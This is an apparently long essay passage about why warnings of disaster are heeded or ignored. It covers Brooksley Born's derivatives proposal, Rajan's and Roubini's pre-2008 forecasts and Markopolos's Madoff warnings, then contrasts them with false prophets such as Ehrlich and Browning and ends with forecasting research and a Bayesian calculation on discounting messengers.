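In 1996 Brooksley Born, who had practised derivatives law for more than 20 years, became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that polices exchange-traded derivatives. In 1993 the agency had exempted customised private contracts from most of its rules but kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation. Born explained in Frontline's *Brooksley Born* that without records or reports the agency had no way of detecting either. It did not learn that Bankers Trust had misled its customers until Procter & Gamble and others sued. Born also had in mind Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in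 1994 after speculating with public money.

In May 1998 the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release", or preliminary paper issued for comment. It imposed no new rule and was mostly a list of questions, such as whether dealers should keep records and report to a regulator, and whether trades should go through a clearing house. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one of them defaults.

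The opposition had started before publication. Lawrence Summers, the deputy treasury secretary, telephoned Born to tell her to stop. Her aide Michael Greenberger, who came into her office as she hung up, recalled in Frontline's *Michael Greenberger* that Summers had cited 13 bankers in his office and predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. The main regulators met at the Treasury on 21 April. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes notes of the meeting, taken by an unknown person and now in the Clinton Presidential Library. According to the notes, Robert Rubin, the treasury secretary, said that the financial community was "petrified" and that the release would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions. Greenspan feared that the business would move to London. Arthur Levitt, who headed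 the SEC, thought it "problematic" for Born's agency to go ahead without the others.

The legal worry was real. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange, so if private swaps counted as futures, a party that had lost money might claim that its contract was void. The SEC told Congress that traditional swaps were not futures and that it doubted the CFTC's authority over them. Born answered that the release concerned only future contracts and left existing ones alone. Levitt later decided that this would have been the obvious compromise. When the interviewer in Frontline's *Arthur Levitt* told him that Born's release had already offered it, he said he could not recall anyone telling him so.

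Within hours of publication, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned the agency's jurisdiction in *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*. They then asked Congress to stop the agency. The Treasury Department told a House committee that their quick response had somewhat reassured the market. But Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, wrote in an e-mail that by the Treasury's reasoning officials "could never discuss possible regulation of any market", and that the Treasury seemed to want to protect traders.

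That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had about $4 billion of capital supporting derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion. By Born's account, none of its banks knew how much it owed the others, and regulators learned of the trouble only when the fund telephoned the New York Fed. The New York Fed persuaded the banks to take the fund over. Less than a month later Congress barred Born's agency from acting on private derivatives for six months. She left in June 1999. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 left most of the market without a regulator, and the market's notional value grew from $95 trillion to $673 trillion by June 2008.

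Events supported Born's warning about the danger of an opaque market. The insurer AIG had sold huge numbers of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, and in 2008 it could not meet its obligations without a government rescue. But Born told Frontline that in the 1990s she had not foreseen a collapse on that scale. Levitt thinks swaps had very little to do with the crisis. The official inquiry disagreed and called the 2000 law a turning point on the way to the crisis, though Born was a member of that inquiry.

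### "Strident"

Most recorded descriptions of Born's manner date from after the crash. Rubin told The Washington Post in 2008 that she had acted in a "strident way", which he thought counterproductive. Levitt told Stanford Magazine that people had described her as abrasive, and he told Frontline that he had heard she was "irascible, difficult, stubborn, unreasonable". But Levitt did not know her at the time, and he could not remember discussing derivatives with her directly.

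Greenberger, who sat behind Born at the April meeting, said that she answered each argument in turn and that nobody shouted. Esther Lardent, a lawyer who worked with Born for years, called her "very polite" and low-key, but unwilling to back away from a fight that mattered. Both witnesses are friendly to Born, but the record from 1998 fits their account better than Rubin's. None of the objections that the Project On Government Oversight quotes from the meeting notes concerns her manner. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, Born (1998) told a Senate committee that her agency had "significant concerns" about the Treasury's bill and asked the senators to consider it very carefully.

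The timing test is inconclusive because Levitt heard the unflattering descriptions while in office, and nobody has dated them more exactly. His memory is also poor evidence, since he asked Frontline's interviewer whether he had really been at the April meeting, although the notes quote him speaking there.

Born's standing probably hurt her more than her manner. She had been a candidate for attorney general, but Greenberger thought Rubin and his colleagues saw her agency as one that dealt in pork bellies. A former colleague quoted in The Nation's *The Woman Greenspan, Rubin & Summers Silenced* said that she "was not playing tennis with these guys". Levitt did recall playing golf and tennis with Greenspan, and he suggested to the film-makers that things might have gone differently if she had got to know the others. Greenberger claimed that Rubin would not take her calls. Born told Frontline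 that Greenberger joked that her critics called her a poor team player but had never given her a uniform.

Born's friend Marna Tucker blamed sexism, and Born has said that some men find it hard to hear disagreement from a woman. Greenspan denied it, pointing out that he had left women in charge of his consulting firm in the 1970s. Greenberger thought her sex was a minor factor.

Levitt's story is the best evidence that Born's reputation did some harm. He accepted other people's description of her and never learned that her proposal answered his main objection. He said that he could have made a difference, but also that she would probably have lost anyway, because Rubin and Greenspan were powerful and had support in Congress. Opposing them, he said, would have taken someone extraordinarily "pugnacious". If he was right, a gentler manner would probably not have changed the outcome.

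### Two warnings at Jackson Hole

In 2003, Claudio Borio and William White presented a paper at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference for central bankers and economists in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Both worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own and use as their own bank. Their paper, *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?*, argued that low inflation could hide danger. Once people trust a central bank to keep inflation low, a boom does not quickly push up the price of goods, so the central bank sees no reason to raise interest rates, and credit and house prices keep climbing. Borio's earlier research with Philip Lowe had found that fast credit growth combined with unusually high asset prices often came before banking crises. Borio and White wanted central banks to be ready to raise rates in such a boom even if inflation was under control.

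Greenspan had given the opposing argument at the same conference a year earlier. He said that a central bank could not be sure a bubble existed until it burst, and that raising rates enough to stop one would badly damage the economy. He thought it better to cut rates afterwards. The objection was serious, and economists still disagree about it.

The BIS kept warning of the danger. In its annual report of June 2007, weeks before the crisis began, it pointed out that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression and that people had also talked of a "new era" before earlier crashes. White had been a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, and both he and Borio wrote in the guarded language of central banking. Although the BIS was firmly an insider, its warnings changed little. Its later advice was less impressive. In 2011 it called for higher interest rates while the recovery was still weak,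 and inflation then fell below target in most rich countries.

Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at Jackson Hole on 27 August 2005, at a conference celebrating Greenspan's career, which was about to end. Rajan was partly an outsider. He was the first non-Western economist to hold the post, and when he arrived in 2003, aged 40, many of his peers thought he had entered the wrong building, according to *Finder of Financial Fault Lines* (Wallace 2015). But he was also a highly regarded professor of finance at the University of Chicago, and he had the most prominent platform in his profession.

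Rajan's talk, published in *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan 2005), begins with how financiers are paid. In the 1950s and 1960s bank managers were cautious because they earned mostly fixed salaries and recklessness could set off a run by depositors. By 2005 investment managers held much of the public's money, and their pay rose steeply when they did well but fell only mildly when they did badly. Clients made this worse by pouring money into successful funds but being slow to leave poor ones.

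Such pay rewards hidden risk. The easiest to hide is "tail risk", a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a trader guarantees $100 million of bonds that have a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming worthless. The guarantee costs $2 million a year on average, but the trader sells it for $1.5 million. The trade loses money on average, but it has about a 90 per cent chance of making a steady profit for five years, and the trader can collect a bonus each year. Rajan's own example was a manager who sells guarantees against default and seems to beat everyone else, but eventually "disaster will strike".

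Managers also have reason to copy one another, since nobody looks worse than their peers if everyone makes the same mistake. Rajan argued that the two habits reinforce each other in a boom, and that low interest rates encourage both by pushing managers to look for higher returns.

Most of his audience thought banks had become safer by selling their loans to other investors. He replied that they had taken on new and more complicated risks instead. They usually kept the part of each package of mortgages that would suffer the first losses, and his figures showed that banks were no further from default than before. Their safety mattered because banks had rescued the markets in earlier crises. In 1998 frightened investors had moved their money into banks, which lent it to companies that could no longer borrow elsewhere. If investors doubted the banks next time, the banks would not have that money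 to lend. He concluded that there might be a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Raghuram Rajan delivered his 2005 warning politely. He opened by saying that the changes in finance had benefited everyone, praised Greenspan's handling of past shocks, and ended by quoting Greenspan's advice to proceed cautiously. His main remedy was modest: fund managers might have to invest perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they ran and leave it there until a year after they quit. He admitted that this was no panacea, since the managers of Long-Term Capital Management had also owned large stakes in their fund.

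### What the critics said to Rajan

Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He called the work "interesting and stimulating" but disagreed with most of it. He said most fund managers worked for large firms that wanted to stay in business for a long time and would not let them gamble with the firm's reputation. He also argued that new kinds of finance had made the economy steadier, since banks had kept lending even though share prices collapsed between 2001 and 2003 and many companies defaulted. If a crisis did come, he said, the Fed could cushion it by cutting interest rates.

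In his talk, Rajan had already questioned the example Kohn relied on, asking whether past shocks had been "large enough and in the right places" to test the system. He suggested that a shock to credit might do more damage than a shock to shares, and explained why in a 2020 interview, the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview*. A pension fund whose shares fall in value can wait for them to recover. A firm that depends on short-term loans must repay them when lenders refuse to renew, and if it cannot, its own lenders may default in turn. That is close to what happened in 2008. Nobody could have proved in 2005 that it would, so Kohn's mistake was reasonable, even though he was wrong about the main point.

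Summers, by then president of Harvard, was blunter, calling the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" (Walker, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*; Business Standard, *India envy*) and "misguided" (Salon, *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun*, 2009). Here the abrasive language came from the audience. In *Fault Lines* (2010), Rajan compared himself, with some exaggeration, to an early Christian among half-starved lions.

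In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan gave two reasons for the hostility to his warning. The first was that some people felt he was spoiling Greenspan's farewell. He thought the more important reason was a shared belief that private firms could look after themselves and that the Fed could clean up if they failed. A tactless choice of occasion is a fault of delivery, but a small one, and the conference had asked him to speak on the subject.

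Another of Rajan's recollections suggests that the messenger mattered little. During the coffee break, two people from private firms told two powerful central bankers that somebody had to stop the firms from taking these risks, because no firm could hold back alone. The central bankers replied that the firms could take care of it. At a meeting of bank risk managers shortly before the crisis, Rajan asked why nobody seemed worried, and one told him privately that anyone who had worried was gone. These are one man's memories, and he has an interest in them, but they match his theory about incentives. If banks were firing their own cautious experts, a polite warning from outside was unlikely to change much.

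### Dr. Doom

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, fit the image of a prophet much better. On 7 September 2006 he told an audience of economists at the IMF that the United States would probably suffer a once-in-a-lifetime housing bust, an oil shock and a deep recession. He said homeowners would default, mortgage investments would unravel around the world, and the losses could cripple hedge funds, investment banks and the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The moderator joked that the audience might need a stiff drink. Stephen Mihm described the scene in "Dr. Doom", a profile of Roubini published in The New York Times Magazine in August 2008.

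The "Dr. Doom" label did not cause the rejection of Roubini's forecast in 2006, since most of its fame came later, when it was almost a compliment. But he already had a reputation for gloom. The economist Anirvan Banerji, who responded to Roubini's talk, objected that the forecast used no mathematical model and treated it as the hunch of a habitual pessimist. This criticism had some basis. In 2005 Roubini and Brad Setser had warned that foreign lenders might soon stop financing America's trade deficit, causing a dollar crash and a jump in interest rates, but the crash did not come. The 2006 forecast described a different route to disaster, so a listener could fairly ask whether Roubini would have found one whatever the evidence. Research on forecasters also suggests that people who correctly predict one extreme event tend to forecast worse overall.

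Still, Roubini's 2006 talk described the crisis more closely than Rajan's did. Rajan explained why the system might be fragile but not what would break it, while Roubini named the trigger and several of the institutions that failed. The objection to Roubini's method was also weaker than it sounded, because the standard models of the time left out most of the banking system and could not have produced a crisis like 2008.

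Roubini had an insider's background, having worked on the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and at the Treasury under President Clinton. When he returned to the IMF in September 2007, the audience took him seriously. Prakash Loungani, an IMF economist, told Mihm that Roubini had sounded like a madman in 2006 and was a prophet a year later. His style was the same both times, but by 2007 mortgage lenders were failing and banks had begun to distrust each other.

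### Bezemer's twelve

After the crash, many officials said that nobody had seen it coming. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, replied in 2009 with a paper, *"No One Saw This Coming"*, which listed twelve people who had. To keep out lucky guesses, he required a public prediction with some indication of timing, an explanation of how the forecaster had reached it, and a link from falling house prices to a recession. The list included the Yale economist Robert Shiller, the British economist Wynne Godley, the Australian economist Steve Keen, the American stockbroker Peter Schiff and Roubini.

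Bezemer's explanation was that most of the people who warned of the crisis kept track of debt. Godley, for example, used accounts in which one sector's borrowing must equal another's lending, which showed that growth driven by household debt could not last. Official forecasters mostly used models in which debt hardly mattered.

The list disproves the claim that "nobody saw it coming." But it is a poor guide to who forecasts reliably because of selection bias. Bezemer did not count people who used the same kind of accounting and predicted crashes that never came, or work out how often his twelve had been wrong. Some of them had poor records on other questions. Schiff expected the dollar to collapse, but it rose during the crisis. Keen lost a public bet that Australian house prices would crash.

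The selection rules also affected which styles appear on the list. Rajan, Borio and White, who had all declined to say when trouble would come, are missing. Requiring a date favours people who speak with more certainty, so anyone using the list to study successful warners would overestimate how many were confident.

Even so, the twelve differed a great deal in manner. When Schiff predicted a recession on CNBC in 2006, the economist Arthur Laffer bet him a penny that he was wrong. Shiller was a mild Yale professor who until 2004 sat on a panel that advised the New York Fed. He warned the panel about bubbles, but the Fed did not act on his warning. In a 2008 article for The New York Times, he wrote that he had given it only "very gently", because he was afraid of being left out of the group.

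### Markopolos and the missing options

Harry Markopolos, a Boston analyst, warned that Bernard Madoff was committing a crime, and the SEC could have checked his claim in a few days. In about 1999, his employer had asked him to design a product that would match Madoff's returns, and he soon decided that nobody could.

Madoff claimed to buy a basket of large American shares, buy options that limited any loss, and sell options that gave up part of any gain. Within those limits, his fund should have risen and fallen with the market, but it hardly followed it. In his 2000 submission to the SEC, Markopolos pointed out that Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the market had fallen in 28.

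Markopolos's simplest argument was that there were not enough options for the strategy Madoff claimed to use. In late 2005, one option contract on the index Madoff said he used covered about $57,000 of shares. Protecting $20 billion, the low end of Markopolos's estimate of what Madoff managed, would have taken about 350,000 contracts, more than the whole market offered. Markopolos also argued that the fees made no sense. He estimated that Madoff was earning about 16 per cent a year and letting the funds that found his clients keep roughly a quarter of it. Someone who could really earn that much would have borrowed from a bank at a far lower rate and kept the difference.

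Markopolos sent the SEC the fullest version of his warning about Madoff in November 2005. It listed about 30 warning signs and two possible explanations. Madoff might be using advance knowledge of his customers' orders to trade for himself, which Markopolos called unlikely, or running the world's largest Ponzi scheme, which he called highly likely.

Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, found in 2009 that the New York staff had distrusted Markopolos almost from the start. He was neither Madoff's employee nor an investor, and some of them thought he wanted a reward, which led them to discount his warning. The suspicion about a reward was weak, because Markopolos had written that the law offered one only if the explanation he considered unlikely was right, and not for exposing a Ponzi scheme.

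The staff distrusted Markopolos, but that does not explain how they handled the investigation they opened anyway. They spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. When an industry regulator told them he had held no options on a particular date, they did not pursue it. In May 2006 Madoff gave them the number of his account at the clearing house where his shares should have been. He later told Kotz that he had expected to be caught within days, but nobody checked the account. Staff who understood options would have caught Madoff by checking it, even if they thought Markopolos was a crank.

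Mike Garrity, an SEC official in Boston, responded better to the same document. He listened to Markopolos, found him credible and passed the case to New York, where Madoff worked. Markopolos and his manner were the same in both offices, so the different responses must be due mostly to the listeners. His well-known insults also came too late to affect how the SEC handled his warnings. He told Congress that the SEC "roars like a mouse and bites like a flea" in February 2009, two months after Madoff confessed.

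### Ideology, interests and cost

Greenspan also rejected a proposal that a colleague made politely and in private. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, a fellow Fed governor, suggested that the Fed's examiners look into bank-owned lenders that were selling mortgages to risky borrowers. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich dropped it. Greenspan later said he had doubted that inspections would catch much and feared they would give bad lenders a seal of approval.

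Gramlich, Shiller, Rajan and the BIS economists were all courteous, and all but Rajan had long-standing ties to central banks, yet they did no better than Born or Roubini. This makes it very hard to believe that Born would have won by being more charming. The comparison can't rule out that her manner hurt her, because the same few men rejected most of these warnings, so the failures are not independent, and the messengers were asking for different things.

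The people who refused to act had different reasons. Greenspan sincerely believed that firms would police one another, and in October 2008 he told Congress that he had found a "flaw" in that view. Rubin's refusal looks more like a matter of interests, and he later earned more than $115 million at Citigroup. He has said that he favoured regulating derivatives, and the 1998 notes record him saying that he did not disagree with the substance of Born's plan. *Brooksley Born and Alan Greenspan* (Mandle, 2008) quotes him as saying that "all of the forces in the system were arrayed against it". If that is true, the industry's power blocked regulation, not Born's "strident" manner. Rubin's defenders add that he thought hers was the wrong agency for the job, according to The Baseline Scenario's *What Did Robert Rubin Think About Derivatives?* (2010).

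Acting on the warnings also had immediate drawbacks, while the harm from ignoring them took years to appear. Born said that private derivatives came to supply about 40 per cent of the profits of many big banks. After Long-Term Capital Management's rescue, even Republicans in Congress talked of regulation, but interest faded after the banks got their money back. It returned after 2008, and in 2010 Congress required firms to report their swaps and to send the standard ones through clearing houses, two of the ideas in Born's release. Clinton said the same year that he had been wrong to take his advisers' word on derivatives.

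Rajan, who later ran India's central bank, has defended the people who ignored him. He told Walker that at any time perhaps 15 people are predicting disaster and one of them will almost always be right, but a regulator cannot know which. That is a good reason to doubt any single forecast, including his own. It is a weaker defence for the officials who stopped Born, because she wanted to collect information that would have helped them judge forecasts.

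## False prophets and the case for discounting, 1980 to 2017

Rajan's excuse for the officials who ignored him was that many people predict disaster and few of them are right. The cases of Semmelweis, Carson and Hansen can't test that claim, because people remember them for being right. Officials also hear from messengers who are just as confident but wrong. Paul Ehrlich forecast enormous famines, Iben Browning forecast an earthquake, and neither disaster happened.

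The best argument for discounting warnings by style starts with false prophets. Nobody can investigate every alarm, and most alarms are false, so an official who gives less weight to a warning because of its prophetic tone may be reasoning correctly, even if the messenger feels insulted.

### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist admired for his work on how butterflies and plants evolve together. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife, Anne, he said that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

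The fear had some basis. Famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s, most of them in China, and the world's population was growing faster than ever. Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia in the 1970s, but they killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions. In the 2010s famines killed 1.1 million, though the world had about twice as many people as in the 1960s. The figures for the 1960s and 2010s come from Our World in Data, as cited in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), an article hostile to Ehrlich that appeared after his death in March 2026.

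It is hard to credit Ehrlich's warning with preventing the disaster it predicted, because plant breeders had started developing high-yielding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed in bulk by 1966, two years before the book. Norman Borlaug, who led the breeding, shared part of Ehrlich's worry. According to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, he said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops were a temporary reprieve and that population control was also essential. A reader in 1968 could therefore have taken the danger seriously and still doubted Ehrlich, who gave a date for the disaster and said it was too late to stop.

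The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity would correct itself, because high prices push people to find more of a material, use less of it or switch to something else. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and let his opponent choose which ones. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth, split equally among copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay any increase in the basket's price by 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

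The bet is weaker evidence than people usually claim. Economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of them, so Simon was partly lucky in his decade. Metal prices also have little to do with hunger, so Ehrlich's famine forecast is a better test, and it had already failed when he made the bet.

None of this did his career much harm. According to the Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity*, he appeared about 20 times on *The Tonight Show* and won a MacArthur "genius" grant and the Crafoord Prize. Econlib (2014) wrote that "few people have done so well by being so wrong". In 2009 Ehrlich said the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic".

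Heeding warnings also harmed people. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits Ehrlich with real scientific achievements but says his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some countries. His audience would have done better to discount his warnings more.

### Browning's earthquake

Browning was a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology. He charged $2,500 for a lecture and $225 a year for a newsletter. He believed that the Moon and Sun can set off earthquakes in places already under strain when they pull unusually hard on the Earth's crust. On that basis he gave a 50 per cent chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. The location made the forecast plausible, because three enormous earthquakes had struck there in the winter of 1811 to 1812.

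Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) rebutted the forecast in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, written for the US Geological Survey. The tidal load Browning feared was 1.006 times the peak of 30 December 1982 and slightly below that of 19 December 1964. No significant earthquake had followed either peak. They estimated the normal chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake at New Madrid in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000.

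Many people trusted Browning because he claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. A listener had taped the talk in which he supposedly did so, and on the tape he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps "a volcano or two", at about that date. The world has about 110 such earthquakes a year, or two a week, so this was almost certain to happen. He had also told a Kansas City company that the US government had at least a 50-50 chance of falling in 1992.

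Browning was a prophet and an outsider, but he was not abrasive, and audiences found him engaging. His only supporter with relevant credentials was the geophysicist David Stewart, who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university and told reporters that "you can't ignore the batting record". In October two newspapers revealed that in the 1970s Stewart had also promoted a psychic's prediction of an earthquake in North Carolina.

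The scare led Missouri homeowners to spend nearly $22 million on extra earthquake insurance. On 3 December, school closures kept up to 40,000 of the state's pupils at home, and more than 30 satellite trucks crowded into New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

Seismologists had discounted Browning from the start, and they were right about the earthquake. But they mostly kept quiet, hoping the story would fade. The federal council that evaluates earthquake predictions had received about 300 since 1977 and investigated few of them. In May 1990, state emergency planners asked it to look at Browning's, and it declined. When the Geological Survey asked again in September, a working group wrote a full rebuttal in less than two weeks. It came out on 18 October, but schools kept announcing closures.

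Spence and his colleagues, one of whom ran the Memphis earthquake centre, reported what they called a strong but subjective impression that people were calmer around Memphis, where the local university had been rebutting Browning for months.

### Fame, confidence and accuracy

Two cases cannot show that confident messengers are generally worse forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected much better evidence for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003 he gathered about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Typically, the experts gave probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock could then check whether events rated at 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time.

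On average the experts barely beat someone who gave all three answers equal odds, and they lost to simple formulas that projected recent trends forward. Events they thought impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they thought certain did not happen. The worst forecasters, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, explained everything by one big idea. The better ones, the foxes, drew on many small ideas and were "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess", as he put it in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than obscure ones. Television producers probably like guests who tell a simple story and express no doubts, which would help to explain Ehrlich's 20 invitations.

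Some hedgehogs said in their defence that they had "made the right mistake", since it is better to warn too often than to miss a disaster. This is a fair point about warnings. When Tetlock penalised false alarms less than misses, the gap between hedgehogs and foxes narrowed.

Tetlock's results support discounting for only one of the three traits of style, certainty, which went with inaccuracy. He did not measure abrasive manner, and outsider standing was a poor guide because experts did hardly better in their own specialities than in other people's. UCLA Anderson Review describes two later tournaments in which academics made monthly forecasts for a year and did no better than members of the public. Seismology is different, because researchers had tested the idea that tides set off earthquakes, and Browning ignored their results.

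Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, asked whether someone who has correctly predicted one extreme event deserves more trust about the next. Using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for The Wall Street Journal, they found that a correct extreme forecast can be a sign of poor judgement. According to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record overall, with an average error of 41.5 per cent against 17.4 per cent for the others.

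Denrell's example was Sung Won Sohn, who foresaw high inflation when few others did. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian clothing maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme events are rare, so a careful forecaster seldom predicts one. People who overreact to striking news predict them often, as Fang explained in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Suppose a crash is coming, and 5 of 50 careful forecasters and 25 of 50 excitable ones predict it. Then 25 of the 30 people who predicted the crash are excitable. Roubini's correct forecast in 2006, a year after he had warned of a dollar crash that never came, fits this pattern.

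The finding is a limited guide to warnings. The Journal's forecasters gave single numbers for ordinary quarters, and Denrell and Fang scored them on how close they came. A good messenger who warns of, say, a 10 per cent chance of a rare catastrophe would usually see nothing happen.

Excitable forecasters benefit from what the public remembers. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) showed that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. This seems to contradict Joshua Lewis's experiments, in which people kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist, and Hansen's complaint that scientists are penalized for false alarms at once. Both are probably true, but of different people. A government scientist who raises a false alarm has superiors and colleagues who will remember it, but a consultant who sells newsletters may have mostly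 customers who remember the correct predictions.

### What discounting is worth

The effect of style on a warning is easiest to calculate in odds. Suppose an official thinks, before hearing who is speaking, that a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the messenger's style is three times as common among people who raise false alarms as among people who raise true ones. The official should divide the odds by three:

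1:19 × 1/3 = 1:57

That is 1 chance in 58, or about 1.7 per cent.

Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion and a $30 million precaution would prevent it completely. If the probability of disaster is 5 per cent, the precaution prevents an average loss of $50 million, so the official should buy it. If the probability is 1.7 per cent, it prevents an average loss of about $17 million, so the official should not.

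The official can also check the claim before deciding. An inquiry might cost $1 million, confirm 80 per cent of true warnings and mistakenly confirm 10 per cent of false ones. If 1.7 per cent of warnings are true, the inquiry confirms about 11 per cent of all warnings, and the official buys the precaution only in those cases. These are the average results, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Spending | Damage prevented | Net gain |
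|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the precaution at once | 30 | 17.2 | −12.8 |
| Inquire first | 4.4 | 13.8 | 9.4 |

An official can therefore have good reason to disbelieve a messenger and still be wrong to ignore the warning. At these costs, the inquiry is worthwhile as long as the chance that the warning is true is above about half a per cent. Style alone could lower that chance from 5 per cent to half a per cent only if the style were about ten times as common among false messengers as among true ones.

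Some warnings are too unlikely to be worth even an inquiry. Seismologists put the odds of the earthquake Browning forecast at 1 in 60,000. At those odds, the expected loss from a billion-dollar earthquake is about $17,000, which does not justify a $1 million inquiry. The federal council could reasonably have refused to study the forecast for its scientific value. But Browning was frightening people in several states, and that alone would have made a quick rebuttal worthwhile.

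Nobody has measured the factor of three. Tetlock's results suggest that it is above one for extreme certainty, but they do not give its size, and for rudeness even the direction is unknown. If Clarke is right that being ignored makes messengers strident, many who are right will sound strident by the time an official hears them. An official can also discount too much by counting related traits separately. Three independent traits at a factor of three each would cut 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but the traits may be related, since an outsider may talk like a prophet because nobody would listen otherwise.

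### The Cassandra coefficient

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy tried to improve on an official's guess with a "Cassandra coefficient," which applies 24 criteria to the warning, the decision makers, the messenger and the critics. Users ask, for example, whether the danger sounds outlandish, whether the decision makers have other plans, and whether the critics dispute the messenger's data or reject the warning out of hand.

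Clarke told Big Think that the messenger matters most. A likely Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who works from data, feels a personal duty to speak and has typically never predicted a disaster before. The checklist also includes "Off-Putting Personality". Bayesian Investor, who used the checklist to score the Madoff case, counted that trait in the warning's favour, whereas an official who discounts warnings by style would count it against them.

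Neither side can use Clarke and Eddy's past cases to settle whether a difficult personality is a sign that a warning is right, because all of those warnings came true. All their past Cassandras drew complaints about their manner, but so do people who are wrong. The seismologist Robert Herrmann called Browning's forecast "alarmist and irresponsible", and critics say the same of Cassandras. To test the idea, someone would have to rate the personalities of people who gave true and false warnings without knowing which were which.

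Browning would have failed the checklist because he was not a seismologist and predicted something alarming nearly every year. Ehrlich would have done better, because in 1968 he was a respected population biologist with plenty of data and was not yet famous for predicting disasters.

Many of the criteria also concern whether people will ignore a warning. That doesn't show whether the warning is true, since an official with other plans will ignore true and false warnings alike.

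The book counts the bank analyst Meredith Whitney as a Cassandra, which shows the danger of choosing them by their correct predictions. In 2007 she correctly warned that Citigroup was in trouble. Bayesian Investor, who picks investments for a living, objected that thousands of similarly competent people issue warnings about particular companies. In December 2010 Whitney told television viewers to expect 50 to 100 or more sizeable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but that wave of defaults never came.

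Clarke and Eddy applied the same method to dangers that had not yet happened, including gene editing, asteroids and AI. For AI, they named Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra. He is a self-taught researcher who fears that people will lose control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. Bayesian Investor thought they described his concerns fairly well but made two mistakes. They wrote that nearly every relevant expert expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI, within 70 years, but fewer than half did. They also said Yudkowsky wanted "checks and balances" on AI, which would do little good in the scenario he fears, where a single AI becomes far more capable than everybody else.

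In The Pennsylvania Gazette, Clarke concluded from such present-day cases that people are failing to act on the advice of experts "who are very likely to be right". His method cannot support "very likely", for AI or anything else, because he had no record of how often the warnings it picks out turn out to be false. A reader replied that he could start a blog for every big city, forecast a severe downturn in each, and be right about a few.

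Clarke's proposal for a National Warning Office in the White House is better than his checklist. The office would look across the whole government for dangers nobody is working on. It would only need to check claims with little effort, without knowing in advance which messengers are right. Bayesian Investor doubted that the office would make much difference but thought it worth trying.

### When the audience knows what the expert wants

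Even a courteous expert with a perfect record may have trouble persuading people. The economist Philippe Colo explained why with a mathematical model in *Cassandra's Curse* (2021). In the model, many people each gain by doing something that harms everyone, such as burning fuel. An expert knows how bad the harm is and wants what is best for the whole group, but the others care only about themselves and cannot verify what the expert tells them.

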